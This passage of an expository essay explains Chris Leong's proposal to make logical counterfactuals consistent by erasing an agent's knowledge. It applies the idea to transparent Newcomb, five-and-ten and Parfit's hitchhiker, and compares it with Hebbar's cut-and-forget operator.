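In *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* (2019), Chris Leong also wants every hypothetical to be consistent. He objects that a CDT agent imagines being a defector until the moment of decision and then magically cooperating. FDT removes some of this inconsistency by changing predictions along with the act, but it still supposes that a function returns an output it doesn't. Leong would instead replace the function, in every process that depends on it, with a similar one that does return that output. He doesn't specify what makes two functions similar enough.

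If the agent knows too much, only one option is consistent with its knowledge. Leong's solution is to erase information until several options are consistent. In the transparent Newcomb problem with a perfect predictor, an agent that sees a full box can deduce that it takes only that box. Erasing what the agent will do means also erasing the fact that the box is full, which leaves two consistent possibilities: an agent that takes one box and gets $1,000,000, and an agent that takes both and gets $1,000. This comparison includes agents that see an empty box, so one has to care about the agent's outcome regardless of what it sees.

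Erasure deals easily with the five-and-ten problem. The agent forgets everything about itself except that it takes the $5 with some probability *p* and otherwise takes the $10. Its expected payoff is 5p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 5p, which is highest when *p* is zero, so it takes the $10 without having to ask what would happen if an agent that maximises money took the $5.

Sometimes the agent needs information that it would like to erase. In Leong's example, an agent that takes one transparent box will later choose between $1,000 and $2,000, while an agent that takes both will choose between nothing and $10 million. To value these later choices, the agent must know that it will choose well, but it may also be able to infer from that knowledge what it does now. Leong recommends comparing policies that cover all the decisions. Taking both boxes and then the $10 million yields $10,001,000, compared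 with at most $1,002,000 for taking one box.

For a hitchhiker with a perfect driver, erasure and Hebbar's cut-and-forget operator give the same values, −$1,000 for paying and −$1,000,000 for refusing. They reach them differently:

| What the hitchhiker knows | Cut and forget | Erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Its source code | Keeps it but cuts its arrow to the output | Erases it |
| That its algorithm returns "pay" | Replaces it with each option in turn | Erases it |
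| That it is in town | Forgets it, as downstream of the output | Erases it, as proof that it pays |
| That the driver is always right | Keeps it | Keeps it |

Erasure makes the supposition possible because the hitchhiker no longer knows which algorithm it has. Forgetting is not enough, since the hitchhiker still imagines that an algorithm that pays will refuse to. Leong regards proof-based methods like Soares and Fallenstein's as tricks that let an agent "act as though we've forgotten without forgetting".

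The two approaches give different answers if the driver occasionally makes mistakes. Being in town is then strong evidence, but not proof, that the hitchhiker pays. If the hitchhiker erases only enough to make both options consistent, it can keep the fact that it is in town, and it refuses to pay. If it erases everything that is evidence about its choice, it pays. But erasing all such evidence removes much of what an agent knows, including facts that no output of its algorithm could affect, such as how its programmers thought. Hebbar's operator uses the direction of the arrows to determine what to erase. Leong's proposal has no equivalent rule, and he leaves the choice of what to erase to future work.
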